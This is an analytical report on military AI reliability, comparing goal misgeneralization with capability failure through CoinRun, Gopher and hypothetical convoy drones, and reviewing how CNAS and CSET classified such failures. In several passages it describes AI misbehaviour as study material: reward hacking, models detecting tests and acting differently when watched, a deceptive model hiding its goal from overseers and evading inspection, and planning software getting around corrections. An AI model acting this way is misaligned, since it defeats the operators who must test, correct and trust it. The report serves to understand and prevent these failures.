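Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance by the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one. Although that chance is 92 per cent here, none of the four thresholds produces both few false alarms and few misses. Kroll and Berzins want safety assessments to check that false alarms are rare enough that operators won't ignore the warnings.

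The random forest in *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* raised few false alarms but missed every new family of attack. A monitor could have caught some of them, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

Having people check flagged images is least practical when conditions change most, because the monitor flags far more of them. With the 5 per cent threshold, the hypothetical monitor raises 559 alarms on an ordinary day, which take about 19 hours of analyst time at two minutes each. If the unit moves to a theatre where every image is unfamiliar, the monitor flags about 6,400 images a day, enough work for 27 people on eight-hour shifts. The unit would benefit from learning on the first day that something was wrong, but it could not keep using the model if people had to check every alarm.

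### Shifts that leave inputs looking familiar

This kind of monitor computes its score from the input alone, so concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged triggers no extra alarms. For example, if farmers' trucks start to carry ammunition, they still look like the trucks in the training images. The monitor also misses decoys that look like familiar tanks, because it scores them as it would real ones.

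A monitor can also miss covariate shift when each image is ordinary and only the mixture changes. In the earlier example of vehicles on grass and sand, shape and background indicated different vehicles in about 11 per cent of the original pictures and in half of the later ones. No single picture would look strange, because the training set contained many with the same mismatch. A test on a whole batch, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, could detect the rise if engineers had thought to measure the mismatch between shape and background.

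New combinations of familiar features cause similar trouble. Shaya's networks usually misclassified vehicle types at 60 degrees if they had been trained on those types only at 15 degrees. A monitor that checked the vehicle type and the angle separately would have classed both as familiar. A monitor that compared whole images might have done better, but Shaya did not test any monitor.

An opponent can look for such gaps. Kroll and Berzins point out that input filters fail against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to get the wrong label while staying close to familiar ones by the usual distance measures.

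### Keeping a model inside its operating envelope

An army can also restrict the use of a model to its operating envelope, the conditions in which testers found it reliable. For a radar recogniser, the envelope might include depression angles from 15 to 30 degrees, open ground without snow and a particular version of the sensor's software.

Kroll and Berzins describe the resulting guarantee as conditional. In their example, a computer is guaranteed to answer within a fixed delay as long as requests do not arrive faster than a stated rate and the hardware does not fail. An attacker can void this guarantee by flooding the computer with requests.

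Conditions in war do not stay inside a model's operating envelope, because the enemy gains by pushing the model out of it. Kroll and Berzins accept this and conclude that the best opportunities for safe use are in controlled settings, such as a gate where a system recognises staff from a known list. A recogniser limited to such settings would be of little help in a campaign.

Still, the objection is stronger for some limits than for others. The aircraft's instruments give the radar angle, and the unit knows the month and the software version, so software can check these facts directly and warn the crew without judging whether an image looks strange. The unit has no instrument to detect whether the enemy has adopted a new kind of net. An envelope therefore protects best against changes the army makes itself, such as the change of sensor in the Air Force test that General Simpson described.

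Kroll and Berzins also warn about small departures from the envelope. If a crew uses the model at 35 degrees and nothing goes wrong, 40 degrees may seem safe too, and crews may gradually stop observing the written limit. By the 3/n bound, ten successful flights at 35 degrees are compatible with a failure rate of 26 per cent. A commander who needs the model urgently may still decide to exceed the limit, but should do so knowing that the test results no longer apply.

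### How unfamiliar data can mislead leaders in a crisis

International crises are rare and differ from one another, so an AI system that advises leaders is likely to encounter unfamiliar data when its advice matters most. In 2023, CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* argued that an inadequately trained system could feed bad information into decisions and lead a state to escalate a conflict inadvertently. CSET also considered interference with AI systems and the discovery of a compromised system, neither of which depends on unfamiliar data.

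Suppose a tool looks for signs that an opponent is preparing to attack. In peacetime tests it flags 90 per cent of real preparations and 5 per cent of other activity. If leaders think the chance of an attack is 10 per cent before the tool raises an alarm, the tested rates imply a chance of 67 per cent afterwards. But in a crisis the opponent may also disperse its forces for protection, which the tool has rarely seen and may confuse with preparation for an attack. If it flags 40 per cent of such harmless activity, the true chance after an alarm is only 20 per cent. Leaders who relied on the higher figure and raised their own forces' readiness could give the opponent a real reason to fear an attack.

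CSET argues that leaders adopt AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy's intentions, but the chance of a technical failure adds a new uncertainty. The argument is based on scenarios rather than a record of crises that AI made worse. Leaders also have other intelligence, and people have misread opponents without AI. An alarm that only prompted analysts to look again would do little harm.

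CSET proposed that militaries use AI for narrow questions suited to it, leave the interpretation of an adversary's intent to people, and consider ruling out AI in some areas. In CSET's example, the tool could count vehicles leaving a base, but analysts would judge why the vehicles had left. This limit makes sense for testing, because people can check a vehicle count against labelled images but may never learn an opponent's intentions. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, similarly finds that a focus on reliability works reasonably well for classifying objects and less well for plans and predictions.

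Unfamiliar data would still be a problem under the limit. A vehicle counter trained without images of snow can give leaders a wrong number, and a number may look more certain than an analyst's opinion. CSET also recommended confidence measures and safeguards to detect a compromised system, and it wanted senior decision-makers to help test the tools they will rely on. A leader who had watched the tool fail in an unfamiliar exercise would have better reason to question its alarm than one who had seen only its average score.

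US policy leaves much of this to commanders' discretion. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09 does not cover systems that analyse intelligence or rank courses of action. A tool that warns of an attack could therefore influence a decision to go to war without having to pass the tests the directive requires for an autonomous drone.

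## How goal misgeneralization differs from capability failure

Capability failure occurs when a system loses the skill its task requires, as the radar networks did in unfamiliar scenes. In goal misgeneralization, the system remains skilful but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Both can produce the same low test score, so testers have to examine what the system did when it failed at its task.

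### The definitions

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) defined goal misgeneralization for agents that learn to act by earning a reward, R, which they call the intended objective. It occurs when an agent earns little of this reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, R′, which they call the behavioural objective.

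To make this precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. Either the agent is heading for some goal, or it is a "device" that reacts to each observation by a fixed rule. The probability of the path under the goal explanation is

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

where the sum covers every goal under consideration and η(R) is the probability assigned to each goal beforehand. A similar sum over rules gives p_dev(τ). The agent has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low and p_agt is on average greater than p_dev.

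Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on artificial paths through a small grid. When the goal had moved but the path led straight to its old position, the path's log probability was −14.1 under the agent hypothesis and −30 under the device hypothesis, so an agent was almost certainly the better explanation. For a path that mostly wandered at random, the values were −72 and −69, and the probability that an agent had produced it was about 7 per cent. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the researchers inferred the goals of their video-game agents from the agents' behaviour.

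*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to any learning system. It defines a model as capable of a task if engineers can quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with training it from scratch. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is still capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to "desire" anything.

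Both papers classify goal misgeneralization as a kind of robustness failure, so it is one possible result of distributional shift, alongside capability failure. Langosco and colleagues later revised their description, replacing "robustness" with "generalization", but kept the same definition.

### Correct and flawed specifications

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the specification is correct. Designers may reward exactly the right behaviour in every training situation, but if a different goal would have earned the same reward in those situations, training does not favour the intended one.

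In reward hacking, also called specification gaming, the specified objective is flawed. For example, the simulated speedboat was rewarded for points, so it circled to collect bonus points and never finished its race. A system that hacks its reward scores highly on the objective it trained on, whereas one that misgeneralizes its goal scores poorly on that objective in new conditions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both can happen together when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system also generalizes badly from it.

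### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was ten points for touching the coin, which also ended the level. The coin was at the right end of every training level, next to a wall.

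They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random place the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Throughout training, moving right had earned the same reward as fetching the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels, only slightly more often than a crude program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. That program collected it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin often lay on the way. Suppose the agent sought the coin in a share q of the levels and otherwise met it as often as the crude program did. Then q + (1 − q) × 0.555 = 0.5913, and q is about 8 per cent. The true share may be lower,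 because a trained agent also dies less often and so reaches more coins by chance. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin was in view behind the agent.

When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward after they made the coin invisible, which is the most direct evidence that the agent ignored it. The coin may have had a small effect on Langosco and colleagues' agent, which missed it somewhat less often than they estimated for a policy that could not see it.

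The agent's goal might have been to move right or to reach the end wall, since either would fit this behaviour. To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. By the 3/n bound, the true rate of stopping there is probably below 2.6 per cent.

Small changes to the training levels can greatly reduce the problem, but they do not always work. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels (about 2,000), the agent went for the coin far more often, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last fifth of every training level, and their agent then collected coins anywhere in the level. But in a maze where Langosco and colleagues had always put the cheese in the top right corner, they had to spread it over quite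 a large area before the agent stopped relying on the corner.

### A language model that asks one question too many

Shah and colleagues also found goal misgeneralization without reinforcement learning, in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave Gopher ten worked examples in which a computer asks the user for the unknown values in an expression such as x + y − 3, then evaluates it. Every example had exactly two unknowns.

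Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded "What's 6?" and gave the right answer only after the user replied. It could still do the arithmetic and request values, but it behaved as if at least one question had to come before the answer. The examples were all correct and the instructions were to answer once every value was known, but no example showed how to handle an expression without unknowns.

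It is sometimes unclear from the training records whether a failure is goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to rob a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggested that it had learned to be informative from mostly innocent questions, for which informative answers were also harmless. But OpenAI had told the people who rated the model's answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded harmful advice. If they did, the failure came from faulty feedback rather than goal misgeneralization, because the model did what its training favoured.

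### A drone that follows a convoy

Suppose an army trains a drone to follow the command vehicle in a convoy of ten. The drone earns a reward for each second it keeps the command vehicle in view, and a transponder identifies the vehicle correctly. Throughout training, the command vehicle carries the tallest antenna. The army later moves this antenna to a supply truck.

The drone shows capability failure if it now loses the convoy at the first bend, and goal misgeneralization if it skillfully follows the supply truck, rather than its intended target, through traffic, smoke and a change of route. If the designers had rewarded it for staying near the tallest antenna because that was easier to measure, it would receive full reward for following the truck, and the fault would lie in the specification.

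A single flight isn't enough to distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failure. Suppose testers fly two drones 100 times each, and each time put the tallest antenna on a randomly chosen vehicle other than the command vehicle. The results below are invented.

| | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the command vehicle | 3 | 6 |
| Follows the vehicle with the tallest antenna | 91 | 5 |
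| Follows one of the other eight vehicles | 2 | 34 |
| Loses the convoy | 4 | 55 |

A test that counted only successes would record 3 per cent for A and 6 per cent for B, and treat them as much the same. To diagnose the failures, testers need to ask:

- **Does the system retain its skill?** Drone A stays with a vehicle in 96 flights out of 100, but B does so in only 45.
- **Does its behaviour consistently serve one alternative goal?** Drone A nearly always follows the tallest antenna. When B follows a vehicle at all, it picks each one about as often as chance would predict.
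- **Did training fail to separate that goal from the intended one?** The command vehicle carried the tallest antenna on every training flight, so following the antenna earned the same reward as following the vehicle.

Drone A passes all three tests, so goal misgeneralization is the best explanation. Drone B shows capability failure. Random placement matters because if the testers had always moved the antenna to the third vehicle, they could not have told whether Drone A was following the antenna or whichever vehicle was third in the column.

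A can meet one definition without meeting the other. Suppose its camera is too coarse to show anything that distinguishes the command vehicle except the antenna. A still follows the wrong vehicle expertly, so this would be goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but not under Shah and colleagues', because no quick tuning could make A follow the right vehicle. Engineers could check whether tuning works by trying it on a few dozen flights with the antenna elsewhere. If A then followed the command vehicle, the case would meet both definitions.

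The closest published parallel is an agent that Shah and colleagues studied in a simulated 3D world. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses. The same agent can therefore show either a capability failure or goal misgeneralization, depending on what changes.

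Following the wrong partner also scored far worse than acting at random. This supports Langosco and colleagues' argument that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than capability failure, because the system can use its skill to cause very bad outcomes. In the convoy case, operators would quickly notice a drone that had lost the convoy, but a steady video of the wrong vehicle might not alarm them. The ranking depends on the task, however, since a drone that loses control and crashes into a crowd does more harm than one that films a supply truck.

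### Whether the distinction applies to image classifiers

An image classifier that relies on a shortcut resembles the antenna-following drone, and Shah and colleagues think it can count as a case of goal misgeneralization. They cite a classifier for wolves and huskies whose developers deliberately chose training pictures in which every wolf appeared with snow. It labeled any picture with snow "wolf" and any other picture "husky", whatever the animal looked like. In their view, it could still detect features in images but pursued the goal of detecting snow. They interpret in the same way a medical classifier that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler.

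Langosco and colleagues are more cautious about applying the term to classifiers. In reinforcement learning, capability roughly means an understanding of how the environment works, and the goal corresponds to the reward, so researchers can define the two separately. A classifier doesn't act in an environment, and naming the right animal is both its skill and its goal, so it is hard to say which failed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls goal misgeneralization similar to shortcut learning but reserves the term for shortcuts in what an agent pursues.

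The diagnostic tests can separate some of these cases. The wolf classifier meets the tests for goal misgeneralization because it performs another task, detecting snow, almost perfectly. Shaya's radar network lost most of its accuracy in new scenes, but nobody has identified another task that it did well there, so capability failure is the safer description. Many classifiers probably fall between the two, because they combine a shortcut with proper features.

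Whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralization or capability failure can also depend on what counts as the system. Suppose the convoy drone consists of a classifier that picks out the command vehicle and separate software that follows whatever vehicle the classifier picks. An engineer who tests only the classifier would find a recognition error, while one who tests the whole drone would find that it skillfully pursues the wrong vehicle. Both would be right, and retraining the classifier would fix both problems, but only the test of the whole drone would show what the recognition error causes the drone to do.

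### Causes and remedies

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why a few informative training situations may not be enough to keep an agent from learning the wrong goal. A situation is separating if an agent that pursues the wrong goal there can earn clearly less reward than one that pursues the right goal. Suppose a share α of training situations are separating, and the total reward in every situation is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal as well as possible then loses at most α on average. Training rarely finds the best behaviour. If it stops within ε of the best average reward and α is no greater than ε, it can settle on the wrong goal.

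In the convoy case, if the antenna were on another vehicle in one training flight in 100, a drone that always followed the antenna would lose at most 0.01 in average reward. Engineers who accepted any drone within 0.02 of the best possible reward could accept that one.

The researchers tested this with a simulated mouse in three maze tasks. The table shows roughly what share of the training levels had to be separating levels for the mouse to learn the right goal under ordinary training.

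| Right goal | Wrong goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Go to the corner where the cheese usually is | 10% |
| Open chests with keys | Collect more keys than necessary | 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Go to the dish where the cheese usually is | 1% |

The share needed differed tenfold between these tasks, so a developer cannot assume that a share that is safe for one task is safe for another. In CoinRun, 2 per cent was enough, but Langosco and colleagues tested no smaller share except zero.

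Their remedy is to have a second program seek out training situations where the agent's regret is greatest. Regret is the best reward an agent could have earned in a situation minus what this agent did earn. A drone that follows the antenna has little regret when the command vehicle carries it and a great deal when another vehicle does, so the program would keep choosing flights where another vehicle carries it. They proved that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best reward in any mix of situations the program can choose from. This holds because a single policy can in principle act optimally in every situation it recognises, so the smallest worst-case regret is zero and a policy within ε of it has regret of at most ε in every situation.

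Real training methods only approximate this result. All the regret-based methods tested learned the right goal in the corner maze when 1 per cent of levels were separating. In the task with keys and chests, though, one of them did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the maximum possible reward was wrong. If no existing level was separating, methods that could only replay levels could not help, but one that could edit them sometimes succeeded. For the convoy drone, nobody would need to suspect the antenna in advance, but the simulator would have to be able to move it, and the reward would have to be correct when the antenna moved.

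Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goal an agent learns when its training is consistent with several. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Most were trained in two stages, with a different object in each. They then offered each agent every pair from 24 objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first.

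The agents' choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and those scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Developers therefore cannot assume that agents will always favour the same kind of feature.

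A preference from the first stage often survived the second, even when the second object lacked the preferred feature. This matters for armies that repair a model by retraining it. A drone retrained on convoys without tall antennas might still turn towards an antenna when one appears, and a test without antennas would not show this. This is an extrapolation from small mazes, but testers could check it with little effort.

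Other remedies bring in people or change how an agent plans. Armstrong and colleagues let their CoinRun agent explore unfamiliar levels without reward and form two hypotheses about its goal. A person then needed only to choose between two pictures, one for each hypothesis. With that choice made, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, compared with 59.13 per cent for the standard agent. Their algorithm is proprietary, and they reported results for only one game. A drone operator might similarly choose between two pictures of vehicles before a flight, but this would work only if the software included the right picture.

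A single remedy can reduce both capability failure and goal misgeneralization. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that propose targets for themselves and estimate whether they can reach them. Better estimates make such an agent less likely to pursue targets it cannot reach and less likely to adopt bad ones.

The evidence is thinner for language-model agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews methods that check each step of a model's reasoning. These methods have worked mainly in mathematics, where a checker can judge each step separately. Their success there does not show that they would detect an agent that takes sensible steps toward the wrong objective over a long task.

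### The dispute over attributing goals to models

Safety failures can also be described without mentioning goals. Researchers cannot observe a model's goal directly, so they infer it from behaviour, and the same behaviour usually fits many goals. On this view, users need to know whether a system's good behaviour in tests will extend to new situations, and saying "the drone wants to follow antennas" adds no information to a record of what it followed.

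CoinRun gives this view some support. The agent's network had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The first part kept the agent moving right through the permeable wall, but the second part's estimates were highest just before the wall. It is therefore hard to say whether the agent's goal was to move right or to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues first wrote that the agent's behaviour "demonstrates" that it had learned to move right, but changed this to "suggests" in the revised version.

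Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, build a mathematical framework around generalization. Designers write many specific requirements, each with its own measure of error, its own kind of situation and an acceptable limit. They train the system on some requirements and test it on others drawn from the same population. The quantity to minimise is

P( average error on a requirement > its limit )

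where P is the probability over requirements drawn at random. For the convoy drone, one requirement might be to stay with the command vehicle when another vehicle has the tallest antenna. A drone that failed it would fail whether or not anyone called antenna-following its goal.

The framework's simplest method needs 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples to estimate the gap between trained and untrained requirements to within 0.1, on a scale based on squared violations, with 95 per cent confidence. Writing that many would be a large job for any programme. Someone also has to ensure that the population of requirements represents the real task, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave as an open problem. In war, the opponent's actions would partly determine which requirements belong in that population.

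A system that tries to do the intended task and fails has a different problem from one that is not trying to do it. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) defines alignment as ensuring that a system "is trying to do what a human wants it to do". A drone that tries to follow the command vehicle and fails should do better with a sharper camera and a faster processor. If the drone has instead learned to follow an antenna, the same upgrades would make it follow the wrong vehicle more reliably. Abdel Sadek and colleagues relay a similar warning that making a system's skills more robust without correcting its goal could make outcomes worse.

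Someone who prefers not to attribute goals to the drone can still accept the example. "It follows the tallest antenna" describes behaviour, and it predicts the effect of a better camera just as well as a claim about the drone's goal would. The remaining disagreement is about whether it is useful to summarise behaviour as the pursuit of a goal, which depends on how well the summary predicts new cases. Brown and Young's scores predicted new cases well for agents with a single simple task.

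Goal misgeneralization is harder to predict in language models. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained or prompted three models to show more of one trait and measured how their other traits changed. Training for cooperation, for example, also made the models comply more with harmful requests. The best predictor of these side effects was how the same training affected other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would be perfect). Forecasts by another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached only about 0.35. Three clusters of traits accounted for about half the variation, so a short list of goals would have left much of the models' behaviour unexplained.

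The difference matters most if a system behaves well only while people watch it. Shah and colleagues describe two hypothetical models that act identically throughout training. One does the task as intended, while the other has a different goal but predicts that its overseers would shut it down if it pursued that goal. Hunter and colleagues treat the change from training to use as another distributional shift, which such a model could detect and exploit. The generalization view can therefore cover this case in principle, but an ordinary test would not reproduce the shift, because the model would detect that it was being watched. Shah and colleagues suggest examining the model's internal computation as well as its answers, although they warn that a deceptive model might learn to evade that inspection too.

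## Whether military analysts distinguished the two

For several years, analysts who warned armed forces about unreliable AI mostly described systems that malfunction or follow incomplete instructions. A survey for the US State Department included a closer distinction in 2023, and in March 2026 a Washington think tank named goal misgeneralization and explained why it matters for national security. Earlier analysts could not have been expected to use the term, because the papers that defined it came out in 2022. Their categories still matter, because an official who misclassifies a failure may pay for the wrong repair.

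### Malfunctions and written rules

At the start of 2021, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) treated unreliable AI mainly as a loss of capability. Its paper *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, explained that machine learning needs large data sets, which may not exist for rare events such as a nuclear attack. Systems trained on inadequate data, or used outside the context they were designed for, are often "unreliable and brittle". The paper also gave brittleness under distributional shift as one reason for caution about AI in early warning.

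Scharre and Horowitz described another problem, closer to a wrong goal. An autonomous system may do something its commander would not have wanted even though it has not malfunctioned. A human crew can take broad guidance, such as to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, and apply it to an incident nobody foresaw. An autonomous vessel would follow its programming even where the rules no longer made sense. Scharre and Horowitz attributed this to rules that people had fixed in advance. They did not consider a vessel that was given the right objective in training but learned a different one.

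That possibility affects one of their proposals, an international agreement on how autonomous vehicles should behave near each other. They pointed out that other countries could observe a vehicle's behaviour even if they could not inspect its code. But suppose a navy trains a patrol boat to shoot only at ships that have fired on it, and every attacker in training switches on a targeting radar just before firing. The boat may learn to shoot at any ship that switches on such a radar. If it did, it would keep to the agreement through years of quiet patrols, then shoot at a foreign ship that had switched on its targeting radar but had not fired.

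Scharre and Horowitz also warned that an opponent may not know whether an autonomous system's action was deliberate. Goal misgeneralization would probably make this worse, because a drone that crosses a border smoothly, evades a patrol and films a base is easier to mistake for one sent on purpose than a drone that tumbles across and looks broken.

### Robustness, specification and assurance

Six months later, Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a CSET policy brief, divided AI failures into three types. They took the scheme from safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory:

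- Robustness failures, in which abnormal or unexpected inputs cause a system to malfunction.
- Specification failures, in which a system is "trying to achieve something subtly different" from what its designer or operator intended.
- Assurance failures, in which people cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it operates.

The analysts put distributional shift and both of their military scenarios under robustness. In one scenario, a missile-defence system mistakes an unusual glare over the Bering Strait for missile launches and fires interceptors. Chinese commanders see the interceptors on radar, believe they are under attack and order a retaliatory strike. In the other, insurgents steal the code of a US targeting aid and work out which painted patterns it classifies as friendly or hostile. They paint the friendly patterns on their own vehicles and the hostile ones on school buses,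 and American analysts order strikes on the buses. Robustness is a sensible heading because the software misclassifies its input in both scenarios.

Arnold and Toner's definition of specification failure would also cover goal misgeneralization, but their explanation is narrower. They write that specification problems arise when no simple rule captures everything people want, and a machine-learning system "can only follow the rules it is given". In one scenario, software that runs power stations for profit wears out the turbines during a heat wave because its algorithm does not account for wear. A better objective would prevent that, but goal misgeneralization can occur even when the objective is right.

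The table applies their scheme to the drone that an army trains to follow the command vehicle in a convoy.

| Fault in the convoy drone | Type of failure |
|---|---|
| It loses the convoy in smoke | Robustness |
| Its designers reward it for staying near the tallest antenna | Specification |
| Its operators cannot call it back | Assurance |
| Its designers reward it for following the command vehicle, but it learns to follow the antenna | Specification by the definition, robustness by the cause |

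The drone that learns to follow the antenna has a specification failure, because it pursues a goal its designers did not intend, and a robustness failure, because it stops working as intended in unfamiliar conditions. Yet it does not malfunction in the ordinary sense, and its reward omits nothing. An investigator who chose "specification" might rewrite a reward that was already correct. One who chose "robustness" might add training flights in smoke and snow, but the drone would still follow the antenna in those conditions. The useful repair is to move the antenna during training, and Arnold and Toner's explanations of the two types do not lead an investigator to it.

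Arnold and Toner recognised that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for. Under assurance, they wrote that a system might learn to resist control as a strategy, but they did not develop the point. In another of their assurance scenarios, software that spreads New York's ambulances among hospitals suddenly sends calls from across the city to a few hospitals in Queens on New Year's Day, and the dispatchers notice but don't intervene. The software might have mishandled the new date, or it might have learned a goal that matched the intended one only until the new year, and the outcome alone isn't enough to tell which. Arnold and Toner classify the case as an assurance failure because the dispatchers didn't step in, whatever the cause.

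Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns*, from the same year, included a mismatch between training and use among the data problems it described. This category covers the cause of both capability failure and goal misgeneralization but does not distinguish between them.

### The distinction in 2023 and 2024

*Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023) lists "outer" and "inner" alignment failure as separate risks. Alignment researchers usually call a failure outer if the training objective is flawed, and inner if the system learns a different goal from the one its objective rewards. Inner alignment failure is therefore close to goal misgeneralization. The company Gladstone AI produced the survey with a State Department grant, but it does not necessarily reflect the department's views.

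Harris and colleagues put AI accidents under yet another heading and discussed brittleness as a limit on the reliability of today's language models. They also used "brittle" more narrowly than most defence writers do, to describe a model that gives very different answers to nearly identical inputs. By that definition, a recogniser that fails consistently and predictably in snow is not brittle.

The survey discusses both kinds of alignment failure under a heading that refers to "very powerful systems", and it focuses mainly on AI that people might be unable to control. An officer buying a surveillance drone would have had little reason to apply that part to the purchase. But the CoinRun agent, a small network in a simple game, showed that a system does not have to be powerful to learn the wrong goal.

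CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers, listed technical problems that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an accidental exchange of weapons caused by AI in command and control. "Alignment, specification gaming" and "robustness" are separate entries, alongside loss of control, calibration and adversarial attacks, so the list distinguishes a system's goals from how well it handles new conditions. But it pairs alignment with the exploitation of flawed objectives, which leaves no obvious place for goal misgeneralization, where a system learns the wrong goal even though its objective was correct. Drexel and Withers thought the listed problems were most likely to cause a catastrophe in combination, and goal misgeneralization is a good example because it requires both a wrong goal and a change of conditions.

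RAND's study of cyber models, also from 2024, measured how accuracy decays, which is a matter of capability. All these documents except the UN institute's *Known Unknowns* come from American organisations, so they are weak evidence of how defence ministries elsewhere classified such failures.

### How *Off Target* separated misalignment from unreliability

*Off Target* (2026), a later CNAS working paper by Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu, defines alignment as ensuring that AI systems pursue intended objectives. The Pentagon's AI office defines it more loosely in its lexicon, as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values in their behaviour and outputs. An official could read that definition as covering lost skill as well as wrong goals, because a recogniser that mislabels a tank as a truck does not give people the output they prefer.

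CNAS describes two ways misalignment can arise, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. Its example of specification gaming is a robot arm, trained on human ratings, that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. Its example of goal misgeneralization is the CoinRun agent. CNAS also gives three reasons, some more convincing than others, to treat misalignment as more than a form of unreliability.

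One is that greater skill can make a misaligned system worse. A targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets will find more of them after an upgrade. Whether the upgrade does harm overall depends on how often the learned goal and the intended one conflict. Let s be the share of missions in which the system achieves whatever it is pursuing, and c the share in which the two goals conflict. Achieving the intended goal is worth 1, achieving the wrong one in a conflict costs h, and failing at both is worth nothing. The average result per mission is then

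s × [(1 − c) − c·h]

Greater skill makes the result worse if the bracket is negative, which happens when c exceeds 1/(1 + h). If h is 9, the threshold is one mission in ten. In peacetime the goals might conflict in one mission in a hundred, so a better camera would help even though the goal is wrong. An enemy who discovers what the system is following can make the goals conflict in every mission.

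CNAS also points out that misalignment can be invisible during development, because a system with the wrong goal can still behave correctly in tests. Capability failure can be invisible too. Shaya's radar network scored high on familiar scenes, and that score did not show that it would do so badly on new ones.

Finally, CNAS expects the errors of a misaligned system to compound. Suppose supply software makes 100 decisions, each sending a surplus truck either north or south. If the directions are random, the imbalance will typically be about 10 trucks, the square root of 100. If the software has learned to send every truck north, the imbalance will be 100. Errors from plain unreliability can be just as one-sided. A model trained only on summer fuel use could send too little fuel to the same mountain post every day in winter. But software that plans towards a wrong goal might also get around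 corrections, for example by finding another route north after a clerk had turned the trucks back. The fuel model would not do this. CNAS's argument is therefore strongest for systems that plan and act over a long period.

CNAS thinks misalignment may be more likely in national security than elsewhere. One reason is that friction, deception and rapid change make conflict prone to out-of-distribution situations, where hidden misalignment is more likely to surface. Opponents will also be trying to disrupt the systems. War therefore mostly exposes goal misgeneralization that training has already produced. Another reason is that developers usually train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but military work can require secrecy, deception and force. CNAS considers it much harder to train a model to use these only when authorised.

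Most of the paper's evidence comes from language models released in 2025. In some misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for the previous model. When its developer, Anthropic, inhibited the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. These results give good reason to doubt that behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use. They do not show that a model given a correct objective learned a wrong one, and the tests did not reproduce military conditions. CNAS acknowledges that there has been little research on whether such conditions make models more likely to misbehave.

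### The escalation example

CNAS illustrates goal misgeneralization with a military system trained for tactical success without regard for strategic stability or escalation. As worded, this sounds more like a flawed specification. If designers reward a system only for destroying targets, and destroying them causes a wider war, the system has done what they rewarded. The power-station software that wore out its turbines failed in the same way.

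The example could still be goal misgeneralization, depending on what happened in training. Suppose a planning system learns in a simulator, where it earns 10 points for each enemy radar it destroys. Its designers want it to avoid escalation, and they may or may not have included a 100-point penalty for causing it. In a real crisis, the system recommends a strike on a radar that warns the opponent of nuclear attack.

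| Escalation occurred in training | Reward included the penalty | Most likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Flawed specification | Add the penalty |
| No | Yes | Goal misgeneralization | Add scenarios in which strikes cause escalation |
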